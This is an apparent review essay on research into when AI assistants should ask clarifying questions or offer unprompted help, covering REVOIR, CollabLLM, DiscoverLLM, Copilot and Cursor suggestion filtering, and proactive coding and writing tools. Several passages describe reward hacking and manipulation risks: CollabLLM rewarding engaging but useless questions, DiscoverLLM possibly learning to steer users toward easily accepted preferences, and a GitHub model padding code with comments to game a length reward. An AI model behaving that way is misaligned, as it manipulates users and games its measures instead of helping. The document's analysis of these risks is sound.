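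The model then drafts an answer and rates how well it would suit each of the five intents. The weighted average of these ratings is the expected reward of answering now. To find out whether a question would help, the model proposes five questions and plays the user for each one, writing the reply that a person with each intent would give. After every imagined reply, it updates the weights, drafts a new answer and rates that answer in the same way. REVOIR compares two values:

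value of asking = expected reward of acting after the reply − cost of the question and the reply

value of acting = expected reward now + expected reward of acting again after a correction − expected cost of the correction

It asks its best question only if the value of asking is higher. If the user cannot correct the assistant, the last two terms disappear.

Suppose the 1947 film has a weight of 0.7 and the remake 0.3, and a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Answering "Edmund Gwenn" has an expected value of 0.7. Asking would identify the right film, so its value is 1 minus a penalty for the question and reply. REVOIR should ask if that penalty is less than 0.3.

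Now suppose the user can correct a wrong answer, with a penalty of k. Answering at once is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − k), or 1 − 0.3k. If a question carries the same penalty as a correction, answering first is always better, because she has to correct the assistant only 30% of the time but would have to reply to the question every time. This works because a wrong name does little harm, but it would not work for a mistake that nobody can undo. REVOIR's penalties can include the harm of a wrong action, but the tests penalized only long messages or questions.

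### Santa Claus and breakfast

The first test used CondAmbigQA, a collection of 2,000 ambiguous questions, each listed with its possible meanings. One AI model both played the user and scored the final answers from 0 to 1. The table shows results with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, as the assistant. REVOIR and the version that chose by information gain each used its smallest word budget.

| Method | Questions, if the answer is final | Score | Questions and corrections, if the user can correct it | Score |
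|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR's method with information gain | 2.0 | 0.526 | 3.6 | 0.560 |
| Asking until uncertainty is low enough | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| Answering at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| Knowing the right answer | 0 | 0.619 | 0 | 0.619 |

REVOIR performed as well as ordinary reasoning while asking about half as many questions, though it used about four times as much text. When users could correct it, it cut its questions from 1.9 to 1.0 and relied on corrections instead. The other methods asked more questions when users could correct them, although they had less need to.

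Where the answer was final, REVOIR's questions raised the score by 0.042 compared with answering at once, or about 0.022 per question. A user who would give up more than 0.022 of the score to avoid each question would have been better off with an immediate answer.

With GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model, REVOIR scored higher than ordinary reasoning. The researchers also varied how much GPT-5.4-mini reasoned before each reply. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers did not improve steadily. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the models used the extra reasoning to write a better answer, not to consider whether a question would help.

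Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite avoided the choice by answering the Santa question directly with a list of the actors from several versions. Answers of this kind scored higher than any method that asked questions, though the scoring favoured them because it did not penalise length. Still, reading two names is less work than answering a question, much as it was easier for NOPA's robot to hand over plates that suited either table.

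The second test, ADAPT, simulates a household robot that cooks meals such as omelettes for someone with hidden preferences, like wanting non-dairy milk or having drinks served before food. The score is the share of those preferences that the robot satisfies.

| Method | Satisfied, familiar people | Satisfied, new people | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asking | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 36.1% | 36.8% | 2 |
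| Fine-tuned to ask (Reflection-DPO) | 44.1% | 42.9% | 10 |
| Always asking | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22 |
| REVOIR without examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2 |
| REVOIR with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2 |
| Knowing the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

Given examples of other people's preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, compared with about 44% for the fine-tuned model, and asked about a fifth as many questions. The 56% is the fairer figure because the 59% came from cooking for familiar people, whose own preferences were among the examples.

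Reasoning about the value of questions does not explain all of this gain. REVOIR did best when it kept a separate probability for each preference, such as "prefers butter over oil". When it had no examples and weighed whole sets of preferences instead, it satisfied only 33% to 36% of preferences, no better than ordinary reasoning.

The penalty for each question was also tiny in this test, at 0.0005, so a question was worth asking if it raised the expected share of satisfied preferences by more than 0.05 percentage points. REVOIR stopped after two questions because it estimated that a third would add almost nothing, yet an assistant that knew the preferences satisfied several percentage points more of them. This may be because REVOIR estimates the benefit of only one question at a time. If it would need two answers before changing its plan, it estimates that neither question would help by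 itself, so it asks neither.

### Training for the whole conversation

An assistant can also learn in advance which questions tend to pay off. Developers usually train language models on ratings of single responses, which favours a full answer over a question because the benefit of a question comes later. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead reward a response for how the rest of the conversation goes. For each response the model might give, they simulate the next few turns with another AI model as the user, then score the result:

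score = success at the task + interactivity − min(λ × length, 1)

An AI judge rates interactivity from 0 to 1, length is the number of tokens the user reads and writes, and λ sets how heavily length counts. The average score over the simulated futures is the reward for the response. In one example, the model learns to ask whether a conclusion should keep the introduction's engaging tone, where a conventionally trained model would write the conclusion without asking.

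This score creates two questionable incentives. A lively conversation can raise the score as much as a correct solution, so the model is rewarded for asking questions that a judge finds engaging even if they do not help. The length penalty is also capped at 1, so once a conversation is long enough, further questions do not increase the penalty.

In simulated tests, the trained model was 16.5% accurate on hard maths problems, compared with 12.5% for the same model with an instruction to ask questions, and its conversations were about a fifth shorter. The instructed model sometimes asked unnecessary questions. Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write documents with one of the assistants. Those who used CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time. This is stronger evidence about disruption than REVOIR provides, because these people had to read and answer the questions.

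CollabLLM looks several turns ahead and does not need a long calculation before each reply. But training fixes the balance between questions and progress, so the model cannot adjust when a user becomes busier. REVOIR can change that balance for every message.

### Goals that multiply as people talk

Both methods assume that the person has one intent, fixed from the start. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. Its open-universe assistance game replaces the fixed reward parameters with a set of goals that can change. A shopper may begin with "buy cake ingredients", narrow this to "vanilla cake for 12", and add "no dairy" after the assistant asks a question. Once the right items are in the cart, the assistant can remove those goals from the set.

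The GOOD method has a language model propose sets of goals in plain words and remove those that no longer fit. The model then compares the sets in pairs and judges which is more likely. The winner gains two points, and the loser has two points counted against it. A set that wins six comparisons and loses one has 12 points for it and 2 against, a win rate of 0.86. Under GOOD, a set is likely enough to act on if its win rate is above 0.85 and the estimate is precise enough. Less certain sets become topics for further conversation.

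Human raters gave GOOD's shopping carts 75%, compared with 65% for an assistant that simply reread the whole conversation before each action. In household robot tasks, the scores were 63% and 44%. The explicit list of goals seems to have kept the assistant from losing track in long conversations.

But GOOD has no way to weigh harm when it decides whether to ask. It uses the same threshold for choosing a brand of flour and for buying a cake mix that may contain nuts, even though one simulated shopper is allergic to nuts. In the shopping test, Ma and colleagues also score only the final cart, so asking many questions lowers the score only if it makes the cart worse.

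### When the person does not know yet

A question helps little if the person doesn't know the answer. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) describes someone who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The first draft is too formal, so she suggests "maybe a unique tone?" The assistant asks what kind of tone, and she doesn't know. The next draft is too emotional, and the one after that is too distant. Seeing those two drafts helps her more than the question did, because she then realises that she wants an essay that is emotionally restrained but personally revealing.

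To train a model for this situation, Kim and colleagues built a simulated user whose intents form a tree. The user may first want an animal in a poem, then discover that it should be a pet, and later that it should be a cat. The user cannot ask for a cat until the assistant mentions or shows one, or gradually leads the user to the idea through near misses such as a dog. The assistant gains a point for each intent the user discovers and loses up to one point for a long response.

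The table shows the share of intents that simulated users discovered, excluding intents that either all or none of the models uncovered. All four assistants are versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Assistant | Stories | Technical writing | Drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 38.2% | 49.1% | 45.6% |
| Instructed to help users discover intents | 37.7% | 43.6% | 40.0% |
| CollabLLM | 37.3% | 45.8% | 43.0% |
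| DiscoverLLM | 42.4% | 49.0% | 51.6% |

CollabLLM did worse than the untrained model in all three tasks because it asked questions that the simulated users could not answer. The comparison is partly circular, since the researchers programmed the users that way. A real person who has never thought about which pet she wants may well say "a cat" when asked.

The evidence from real people is weaker. Seventy-five people wrote a story, poem or essay with one of three assistants. Of those who used DiscoverLLM, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model. With about 25 people in each group, that is a difference of one person. But DiscoverLLM reached high ratings earlier in the conversation. Some participants said it anticipated what they were thinking, while others found its options overwhelming or standardised.

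A deeper difficulty is deciding what counts as help. Kim and colleagues assume that the assistant only reveals preferences the person already leans towards, but they acknowledge that someone with no initial direction may form her intent during the conversation, which gives the assistant more influence over it. If the assistant shows her three stories about cats and she settles on a cat, we can't tell from her choice whether she discovered a preference or adopted a suggestion. The assistant would receive the same reward either way, so training could teach it to steer people towards whatever they accept most readily.

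Microsoft's hidden experts had a similar problem when volunteers tried the features they suggested, but those volunteers had a task that the advice could help or hinder. In the essay example, the user may have no settled goal to measure the advice against. The value of information is then hard to define, because it depends on a reward that the question itself can change. The researchers found a genuine change of mind in only four of their 75 conversations. This suggests that preferences were stable once people had expressed them, but it doesn't show where those preferences came from.

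### Requirements that nobody mentions

People also leave out things they would consider obvious. In one scenario from *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026), a user asks an assistant to connect a colleague's AirPods so that the two of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. If the assistant only connects the AirPods, each person hears one stereo channel, and one earbud is much quieter because the phone's sound balance is set far to the right. The assistant also has to switch to mono, centre the balance and restart the podcast, which pauses when the sound setting changes.

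The assistant can learn all this by checking the phone's settings, without interrupting the user. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tested 16 models on 205 such scenarios in a simulated iPhone and did not allow clarifying questions. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of scenarios and an average of 72.7% of the requirements per scenario. A common failure was to act without first inspecting the phone. Extra reasoning added about 1.5 percentage points for two models and nothing for the others.

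The researchers kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed, so the 48.3% does not show how often assistants mishandle ordinary requests. The models also date from February 2026 or earlier. The requirements reflect what the researchers think users would want, which may not match what a particular user wants. For example, someone might have moved the sound balance to the right because she hears better in that ear, and centring it would undo a setting she needs.

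In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) tested whether questions help uncover hidden goals. They give the example of a bank customer who asks a chatbot to pay her rent. She expects it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month, but it pays immediately from her current account and leaves her overdrawn.

Their experiment used standard planning puzzles in which a person gives a robot only some of her goals. The models saw her mistaken beliefs about the situation and the plan she expected the robot to follow, and had to name all her goals. None asked a question unprompted, though the instructions called for an answer. The researchers then had the models ask questions, and another AI model answered in the person's role. The table shows the share of hidden goals that two models found.

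| Puzzle | Gemma, without questions | Gemma, with questions | Qwen, without questions | Qwen, with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 33% | 66% | 44% | 47% |
| Making snacks | 49% | 55% | 52% | 48% |
| Delivering packages | 37% | 52% | 66% | 57% |
| Planetary rovers | 48% | 60% | 75% | 70% |
| Satellites | 30% | 37% | 55% | 51% |

Questions helped Gemma in every puzzle but made Qwen worse in four out of five. They also increased the share of answers that included goals the person did not have, from 17% to 33% for Gemma and from 11% to 36% for Qwen.

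In theory, if asking is no burden, an answer cannot do harm on average, because the assistant can always ignore it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove a version of this result for an assistant that updates its belief correctly. Qwen evidently did not update correctly. The simulated person sometimes gave false or confused answers, which a good assistant would have given less weight. An assistant that handles answers badly should ask less often than the standard calculation implies, because in addition to the burden of asking, the answer could lead it to act worse.

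### Simulated patience

REVOIR's tests also relied on simulated users, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared theirs with human judgments. Nine volunteers read finished conversations and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. The volunteers agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. But they would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected, so real people might correct the assistant less often than the simulated users did.

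The researchers also simulated an inattentive user, who responded to a fifth of the questions with remarks such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR still did well. A real person who says this may also want the questions to stop, but the simulated user was no more annoyed by the next question.

The message penalties have the same limitation. In the main tests on ambiguous questions, there was no penalty for assistant messages under 100 words or user messages under 50. Above those limits, the penalty rose steadily and reached 1 at twice the limit. Most clarifying questions are much shorter than 100 words, so the assistant could ask ten of them without a penalty for their length. REVOIR asked few questions mainly because its estimates of the answers' value were low.

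Users can change these limits, but word count is a poor measure of how disruptive a question is. "All forty?" is only two words, but it could make the woman with the photos forget which picture she was about to send to her sister. REVOIR could instead base the penalty for asking on an estimate of how busy she is, such as BusyBody's, and raise it each time she ignores a question.

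## Coding and writing assistants that offer help unprompted

REVOIR's simulated users never tired of its questions. Code completion offers evidence from real people, because programmers accept or reject suggestions all day and their software records each decision. A completion tool predicts what a programmer will type next and shows it as grey text after her cursor. She presses a key to accept it or keeps typing to reject it. Rejecting a bad suggestion takes some effort, because she first has to read enough of it to know that it is bad.

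### The time spent checking suggestions

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) measured this effort with 21 programmers who used GitHub Copilot, a code completion tool. Each person worked on a task for up to about 20 minutes, then watched a recording of the session and labelled what they had been doing at each point as one of 12 activities, such as writing new code or waiting for a suggestion.

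On average, the programmers spent 22.4% of the session checking Copilot's suggestions, more than on any other activity, and 14% writing new code. Activities that exist only because of Copilot, including checking and correcting its suggestions and wording comments to get better ones, took 51.5% of the session in total.

A good suggestion also spares the programmer from writing the code, so that half of their time wasn't necessarily wasted. The results can't show whether people gained or lost time overall, because nobody in the study worked without Copilot. Eleven of the 21 had never used it before, and the version they used dates from August 2022.

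The labels did reveal work that ordinary usage logs miss, because a log shows an acceptance whether the programmer checked the suggestion before or after accepting it. Programmers sometimes accepted a suggestion before checking it. Some wanted to see it with the editor's colour coding. In other cases, Copilot was offering code one line at a time, and a line might rely on a function that Copilot had not yet written. Programmers later edited 53% of the suggestions they accepted before checking, compared with 18% of those they checked first.

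### When a suggestion saves time

In later work, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, compare the time a programmer needs with and without a suggestion. Let p be the probability that she accepts it. She spends V seconds checking it and L seconds waiting for it to appear. If she accepts it, she spends E seconds correcting it. If she rejects it, she spends W seconds writing the code herself:

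time with the suggestion = V + L + p × E + (1 − p) × W

Without the suggestion, she would just spend W seconds writing. Showing it therefore saves time only if:

p > (V + L) / (W − E)

Suppose a programmer would take 30 seconds to write the code herself or 10 seconds to correct the suggestion, and she spends 4 seconds checking it and 1 second waiting for it. The threshold is 5/20, or 0.25. LookOut's formula for the action threshold gives the same answer, because a rejected suggestion loses her 5 seconds and an accepted one saves her 15. If she is in the middle of a difficult thought and needs 10 seconds to check the suggestion and find her place again, the threshold rises to 11/20, or 0.55.

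In practice, Mozannar and colleagues could not predict these times. Their best model of checking time was little better than assuming the typical time in every case. So they trained a model to predict only p, and hid suggestions when p fell below a fixed threshold.

The data came from 535 Copilot users at Microsoft, who accepted about a fifth of nearly 169,000 suggestions over two weeks. The model used clues such as the programmer's last few actions, the length of the suggestion and Copilot's confidence in it. A simpler model used only the code and recent history. Because someone who has rejected the last 30 suggestions, for example, will probably reject the next, this model could sometimes rule out a suggestion before Copilot had produced it.

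The table shows two settings of the rule, tested on past suggestions. Programmers had accepted 22.5% of those suggestions. The last two rows can be calculated from the others.

| | Milder setting | Stronger setting |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions hidden | 25.3% | 52.9% |
| Hidden suggestions that programmers had rejected | 94.7% | 91.3% |
| Accepted suggestions lost | 6% | 20% |
| Acceptance rate for the suggestions still shown | 28% | 38% |

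The stronger setting hides more than half of the suggestions, including a fifth of those that people wanted. Mozannar and colleagues estimate that this raises the acceptance rate to 45.6%, but they expect the true rate to be lower. One reason is that their formula subtracts 4.6% of the accepted suggestions, when it should subtract accepted suggestions equal to 4.6% of all suggestions.

Nobody in this test worked with the rule switched on, so the test shows only how well the model predicts past decisions. The model also lacked information about what the programmer was doing, which the log does not record. This evidently matters a good deal to whether she wants a suggestion. For the 21 programmers who had labelled their own sessions, a model without the labels correctly predicted whether they accepted a suggestion 62% of the time, slightly worse than always predicting a rejection. With the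 labels, accuracy rose to 84%.

### Cursor's rewards for staying silent

A filter like this hides suggestions that another model has already written. The company behind the code editor Cursor instead trained the model that writes the suggestions to show nothing when its confidence is too low. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a company post by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains the method. The post is listed in Plushcap's *September 2025 Summaries* (2025).

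In their simplified example, the model gains 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 if she rejects it, and gets nothing if it stays silent. The expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when the probability of acceptance is above 0.25. To set a different threshold t, Cursor could use a reward of 1 − t and a penalty of t.

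With these numbers, an unwanted suggestion is a third as bad as a wanted one is good. Copilot seems to have used a more permissive rule. Jackson and colleagues report that in 2022 Parth Thakkar found a filter in Copilot that hid any suggestion scoring below 15%. They guess that the score was the probability of acceptance. If so, Copilot's filter implied that an unwanted suggestion was only about a sixth as bad as a wanted one was good. Cursor's real reward also depends on a suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code, so its actual threshold may not be 25%.

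The model learns by trial and error on Cursor's users, varying its behaviour at random. The variation is necessary because if the model always stayed silent in some situation, programmers would have no suggestions to accept, and it could never learn that they wanted help there. The training method also needs reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor releases an update, collects new reactions and trains again. Each round takes up to two hours.

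The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate, so almost the whole reduction was in suggestions that people did not want. For example, if programmers had been accepting 20 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79, accept about 20 and reject 59 instead of 80.

That is a substantial cut in false alarms, although the post does not report whether programmers finished their work sooner. The model may also have learned that busy programmers accept fewer suggestions. But the simplified reward applies the same penalty for a rejected suggestion however hard the programmer was concentrating.

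### Choosing a moment in the programmer's work

A completion is usually short and appears where the programmer is already looking. Other assistants open a conversation or offer to review her code, which takes more of her attention. *Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is a randomized study of how the design and frequency of such offers affect programmers. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites it among the evidence that suggestions at regular intervals interrupt people's work and reduce their focus. It also takes from the earlier study the idea of a proactive assistant that catches what the programmer has overlooked.

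*Assistance or Disruption?* compares three versions of an assistant called Codellaborator, each tested with the same 18 students. The first version only answered requests. The second also offered help unasked, in response to six kinds of cue, such as the user selecting some code. The third added visible signs of what the assistant was doing and where. The students worked more efficiently when the assistant took the initiative than when it waited for requests, but its interventions also disrupted their work. The visible signs reduced the disruption and helped the students keep track of the assistant.

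Both studies used set tasks in a controlled setting, and people may react differently to interruptions during their own work. Kuo and colleagues therefore added ProAIDE, a proactive feature, to Fleet, a code editor made by JetBrains. Fifteen professional developers used it for five days on their normal work. The researchers recorded 5,732 interaction points, including 229 offers of help that ProAIDE made at three kinds of moments.

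| Moment | Offers | Developer opened the offer |
|---|---|---|
| After a commit (saving a finished set of changes to the project's history) | 155 | 52% |
| After asking the AI for an edit in vague terms | 35 | 46% |
| After turning down an edit by the AI | 39 | 31% |

Developers actively dismissed 62% of the offers that came after they declined an edit, and one said these offers felt "like advertisement". But another developer was "still in the mindset of wanting to submit good code" after a commit. This difference fits Iqbal and Bailey's idea that people have less to hold in memory between tasks.

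But people may have preferred the offer made after a commit because of its content or placement rather than its timing. It was an offer to review finished work, whereas after a declined edit ProAIDE offered more of what the developer had just refused. The review offer also appeared in the upper-right corner of the screen, while the others appeared near the cursor.

The gap between 52% and 46% is too small to mean much, since it amounts to two of the 35 offers that followed vague requests. Distinguishing a gap this small from chance would take roughly 1,100 offers at each moment, even if every offer went to a different developer. The rates stayed fairly steady over the five days, which Kuo and colleagues take as a sign that the interest was not just due to novelty. But the number of active users fell from 18 to 8 over the same period (the logs include some people who did not finish the study),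 and those who stayed may have liked the feature more from the start.

### Why proactive suggestions took less time to read

Developers responded to a suggestion in an average of 45.4 seconds when ProAIDE started the conversation, and 101.4 seconds when they started it themselves. Kuo and colleagues see this as evidence that well-timed suggestions are easier to understand.

A simpler explanation, which the researchers also acknowledge, is that the suggestions differed in kind. When developers asked for help, 42% of the suggestions were example snippets that they had to adapt. When ProAIDE offered help unprompted, only 15% were, and most of the rest were changes that developers could apply with a click. Developers who ask for help may also have harder questions.

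Timing started when a suggestion appeared and stopped when the developer accepted or copied it. The averages therefore leave out suggestions that developers read and abandoned, which are the most likely to have wasted their time. They also leave out the time developers spent writing their own requests. Including that time would make the comparison fairer and might increase ProAIDE's advantage.

The statistical test adds some doubt because it is designed for paired measurements, such as the same person's times under two conditions. The study had 33 conversations of one kind and 50 of the other, and the researchers sampled at random to make the numbers equal. The two averages are far apart, but the test gives little reason to attribute the difference to the timing.

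Developers' opinions were mixed as well. Two-thirds said the feature helped them finish tasks more quickly, but only 27% considered its suggestions reliable.

### Finished sentences or questions

Writers can't test a suggestion by running it, as programmers often can, and they may care more about having written the text themselves. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied unprompted help for writers in *Proactive AI as a Catalyst for Creativity?*, using 15 pairs of people. One member of each pair outlined stories while the other secretly played the AI, as the hidden experts had done in Microsoft's study of Excel users. The helper could see the writer's face and screen and hear her think aloud, and chose from drafts that a language model produced every ten seconds.

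Each writer had two 45-minute sessions. In one, the suggestions were finished sentences that she could add to her story with a click. In the other, they were questions about where the plot might go, and clicking one didn't change the story. Yin and colleagues call the sentences "intrusive" and the questions "non-intrusive".

With questions, writers felt more autonomy and a stronger sense that the work was theirs, but they also found the task more mentally demanding and felt more time pressure. One complained that having to understand the AI's storyline and fit it into his own broke his train of thought. This evidence suggests the labels are only half right, because the finished sentences intruded more on the writers' choices while the questions took more of their attention.

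Writers typed about 1.2 times as fast as usual after a suggestion, and Yin and colleagues conclude that proactive help lets people who are stuck resume work. But helpers watched for frowns and pauses, and writers often speed up after a pause anyway. The study had no sessions in which the helper stayed silent, so it is hard to tell how much the suggestions contributed.

The researchers also argue that an AI can contribute a lot without reducing writers' autonomy if it inspires them to develop their own ideas. They measure creativity by how much the wording of the new text differs from that of the text before it, so a sudden change of subject would score well whether or not it improved the story.

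### Helpers that the writer sets up

In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026) let writers describe when they would want help, rather than having a hidden person judge the moment. Sixteen employees of a large software company created AI "partners" and wrote with them for a week. For each partner, the writer specified its role, the events that should make it consider speaking, and when its help would be useful. One partner, for example, suggested a character's possible thoughts when knowing them would help the writer.

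When an event occurred, a language model checked the recent text and typing against these instructions and chose up to two partners, or none. A small tag then appeared beside the text. The writer could click it to read a suggestion, phrased as a question, and then ask the partner to write the text for her. If she did nothing, the tag faded after 15 seconds.

| Event | Tags shown | Ignored | Read only | Asked the partner to write |
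|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long pause | 660 | 64% | 23% | 12% |
| End of a sentence | 295 | 56% | 15% | 29% |
| Selecting text | 145 | 35% | 10% | 54% |
| All events | 1,100 | 58% | 20% | 22% |

The response to selected text was high partly because the trigger was close to a request for help. By default, a writer had to select a passage and then do nothing for five seconds, knowing this could bring up a partner. A pause in typing is far more ambiguous, as Lumiere's designers recognised. Participants said they might stop typing because they were stuck or because they were concentrating.

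The tags appeared about once per minute of writing, yet participants rated the timeliness of the help 7.9 out of 10 on average. They ignored more than half of the tags, so the high rating suggests that a false alarm can be almost harmless if it is faint enough and needs no reply. But the study had no comparison group, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the partners improved anyone's writing or productivity. All the participants already used AI for writing at least weekly, so they may have been unusually patient with it.

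### Timing, visibility and control

The strongest evidence on timing shows that simple triggers are unreliable, because a pause or a completed sentence can mean either that a person wants help or that she is busy. The JetBrains results suggest that finishing a piece of work is a good moment for a review, but they don't prove it. To isolate the effect of timing, a researcher could prepare one suggestion and decide at random whether to show it immediately or after the next commit, but none of these field and writing studies did this.

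Codellaborator became less disruptive when it showed more on the screen, whereas the writing partners relied on small tags that disappeared. The two designs made different things visible, so these findings do not necessarily conflict. Codellaborator's signs helped people follow what the assistant was doing without having to work it out. Each tag was a request for attention, which people liked being able to refuse without doing anything.

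People may notice faint signals too late or not at all. In the study by Yin and colleagues, suggestions waited in a side panel, and the AI and the hidden helper also needed time to produce them. Writers had often moved on by the time they read one. One writer found it too late to use plot ideas because she had already written the next part. Zhang and colleagues know how many tags people ignored, but not how many they failed to see. Their records also don't show when a partner should have appeared but did not, though one participant remembered thinking, "That was a good time for one to like pop in."

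Seven developers who tried an early version of ProAIDE thought it intrusive when the chat panel opened by itself, so Kuo and colleagues made ProAIDE ask first. In the main study, one developer wanted a keyboard shortcut for calling up help. Another wanted ProAIDE to go straight to the chat without asking, but also found it annoying to dismiss its offers. A single default is unlikely to suit both developers, or even the second one all the time.

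Letting people choose their own settings is an obvious remedy, but it takes effort. Writers created 54 partners for the week-long trial and used 35 of them in only one session. Before each piece of writing, they had to predict where they would get stuck. Some also wanted less control in one respect, because they worried that an always-present button offering to write the text would tempt them to click before they had thought the idea through.

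### Does acceptance measure benefit?

The acceptance rate is an attractive measure because Cursor and Copilot can record how often people accept suggestions at a large scale without surveying them. Mozannar and colleagues describe a survey of over 2,000 Copilot users in which perceived productivity correlated reasonably well with how often users accepted suggestions. But they also describe an experiment in which 24 people clearly preferred working with Copilot and were not significantly faster with it, so perceived productivity may not be enough to show that an assistant speeds up work.

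By the formula for time saved, an assistant that maximises acceptance can choose a suggestion that wastes time over one that saves it. Suppose Copilot suggests a single word that would take the programmer one second to type and 1.5 seconds to check. Even if she accepts it 90% of the time, she loses an average of 0.6 seconds. The earlier suggestion takes 5 seconds of checking and waiting and spares her 20 seconds of work if she accepts it, so even with an acceptance rate of 30%, it saves her an average of one second.

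Mozannar and colleagues tested for this bias with 164 programming problems. They gave their acceptance model the start of a correct solution and had it score continuations of every possible length, from one word fragment to the whole remainder. Since every continuation was correct, the complete one would usually have been the most useful. But when the model was given at least one line of the solution, the highest-scoring continuation covered no more than the first fifth of the remaining code for more than 60 problems. For at least 40, it was only the first word fragment. The researchers caution that the Copilot suggestions they trained the model on may themselves have been short.

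GitHub had the same problem with Copilot. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimised for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also measures how many of the accepted characters stay in the code, which would catch some of the suggestions that programmers accept and later correct.

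Counting characters, by contrast, favours longer completions. An early version of GitHub's training rewarded length too much, and the model learned to pad its code with comments. GitHub responded by penalising unnecessary comments and tracking several measures at once. A programmer may also keep code because she missed a mistake in it, and the retained characters would still be counted as a success.

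Accepting suggestions may even have a downside for writers, since people in the story-writing study who accepted more of them felt less autonomy. Writers also thought the sessions with questions about plot did more to improve their skills, although the questions could not be inserted into the text. A measure based on accepted text would not count that benefit, or the idea a programmer takes from a rejected suggestion.

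People accepted fewer than one in ten suggestions from the assistant trained to empower programmers, and acceptance data don't show how long they spent reading the rest. Researchers could find out by withholding a small share of suggestions at random and comparing how long programmers take to finish the same kind of code with and without them. GitHub tests new models on live users, but the measures it lists cover the suggestions and how quickly they arrive, not how long the programmer's work takes.

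## Poppins and other assistants that infer objectives from the screen

A code completion tool sees only the file being edited, and a writing assistant sees only the draft, so both miss context such as a complaint the user just read from a colleague or a deadline that night. Some newer assistants watch the screen, and an AI model describes in plain words what the user seems to be trying to do. The user can read and correct this description, which isn't possible with the probabilities inside NOPA or AssistanceZero.

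### From a screenshot to a custom tool

*Just-In-Time Objectives* (Lam, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes Poppins, a browser extension that guesses what a person wants at a particular moment and then produces advice or a small piece of software to help. When the user clicks a button, Poppins captures the page she is looking at. A language model analyzes the type of task, her progress, the audience and how she might react to help. It then writes one or more objectives, each with a name, a one- or two-sentence description and a weight from 1 to 10. The weights rank the possible goals by importance, but Poppins doesn't estimate how likely the person is to have each one.

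Poppins adds the objective with the highest weight to the instructions of other AI models. One model uses it to generate several possible forms of help, and another uses it to score them.

Lam and colleagues illustrate Poppins with Mary, an invented researcher who is drawing a diagram of an AI system in a design program. From her screen, Poppins infers the objective "Create clear visual representations of the AI system". It then proposes three tools: one for drawing connections between components, a gallery of templates, and one that makes colours and formatting consistent. It picks the first, and a model writes the code. A panel opens with blocks that Mary can drag and connect, already labelled with the parts of her system. When she asks for feedback, an AI "expert" flags the difference between "goals" and "objectives" as confusing, and she decides to add a worked example below the blocks.

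At any stage, Mary can choose a different objective, rewrite one, add her own or delete one. She can change the tool designs in the same way. The process takes one to three minutes, so a wrong objective can waste much more of her time than an unwanted line of code.

### Accurate guesses and important ones

Lam and colleagues tested the objectives on screenshots of people's own work. They compared the resulting help with what the same model offered when given the same screenshot but no objective.

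| Result | 14 people, 70 screenshots | 205 people, 410 screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Objective rated accurate or very accurate | 75% | 77% |
| Choice of experts preferred with an objective | 86% | 71% |
| Tool design preferred with an objective | 73% | 66% |
| Feedback preferred with an objective | 71% | 66% |

In the larger study, people first chose their most important goal from three guesses or typed their own. Poppins worked from that goal, but the other model never received it. These preferences therefore show the value of a guess that the person has already checked.

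People chose the highest-weighted guess as their most important goal in 43% of cases, chose the other two guesses in 30% and 25%, and typed their own goal in 2%. An assistant that acted on its highest-weighted guess would have missed the most important goal in 57% of cases, even though people rated most of those guesses accurate. For example, a person revising a paper may want to clarify the text but care more about answering a reviewer.

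The tests also left out moments when nobody wanted help. A program selected the smaller study's screenshots partly for how much AI could help with them, and people in the larger study chose moments when they might benefit from AI help. *ProAgentBench* (2026), a test for assistants that watch the screen, treats when to help and how to help as separate decisions. Poppins mostly lets the user decide when to get help by clicking the button.

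Seventeen people then used Poppins on their own writing. They rated the quality of its expert advice at 2.0 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 1.4 for an ordinary chat assistant. This difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test. Fewer participants rated the quality of the custom tools good or very good (59%) than did so for the chat assistant (65%), and 11 of the 17 preferred the expert advice to the tools. Some of the others were enthusiastic about the tools, including a bioengineering student who received a laboratory protocol generator they would never have thought to ask for.

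### Building up an account of a person

Poppins starts afresh with each screenshot, whereas the system in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) builds a lasting account of a person from everything on their screen. This account, called a General User Model, is a collection of statements such as "is struggling with the technical evaluation". Each statement has a confidence score and a decay score for how quickly it goes out of date.

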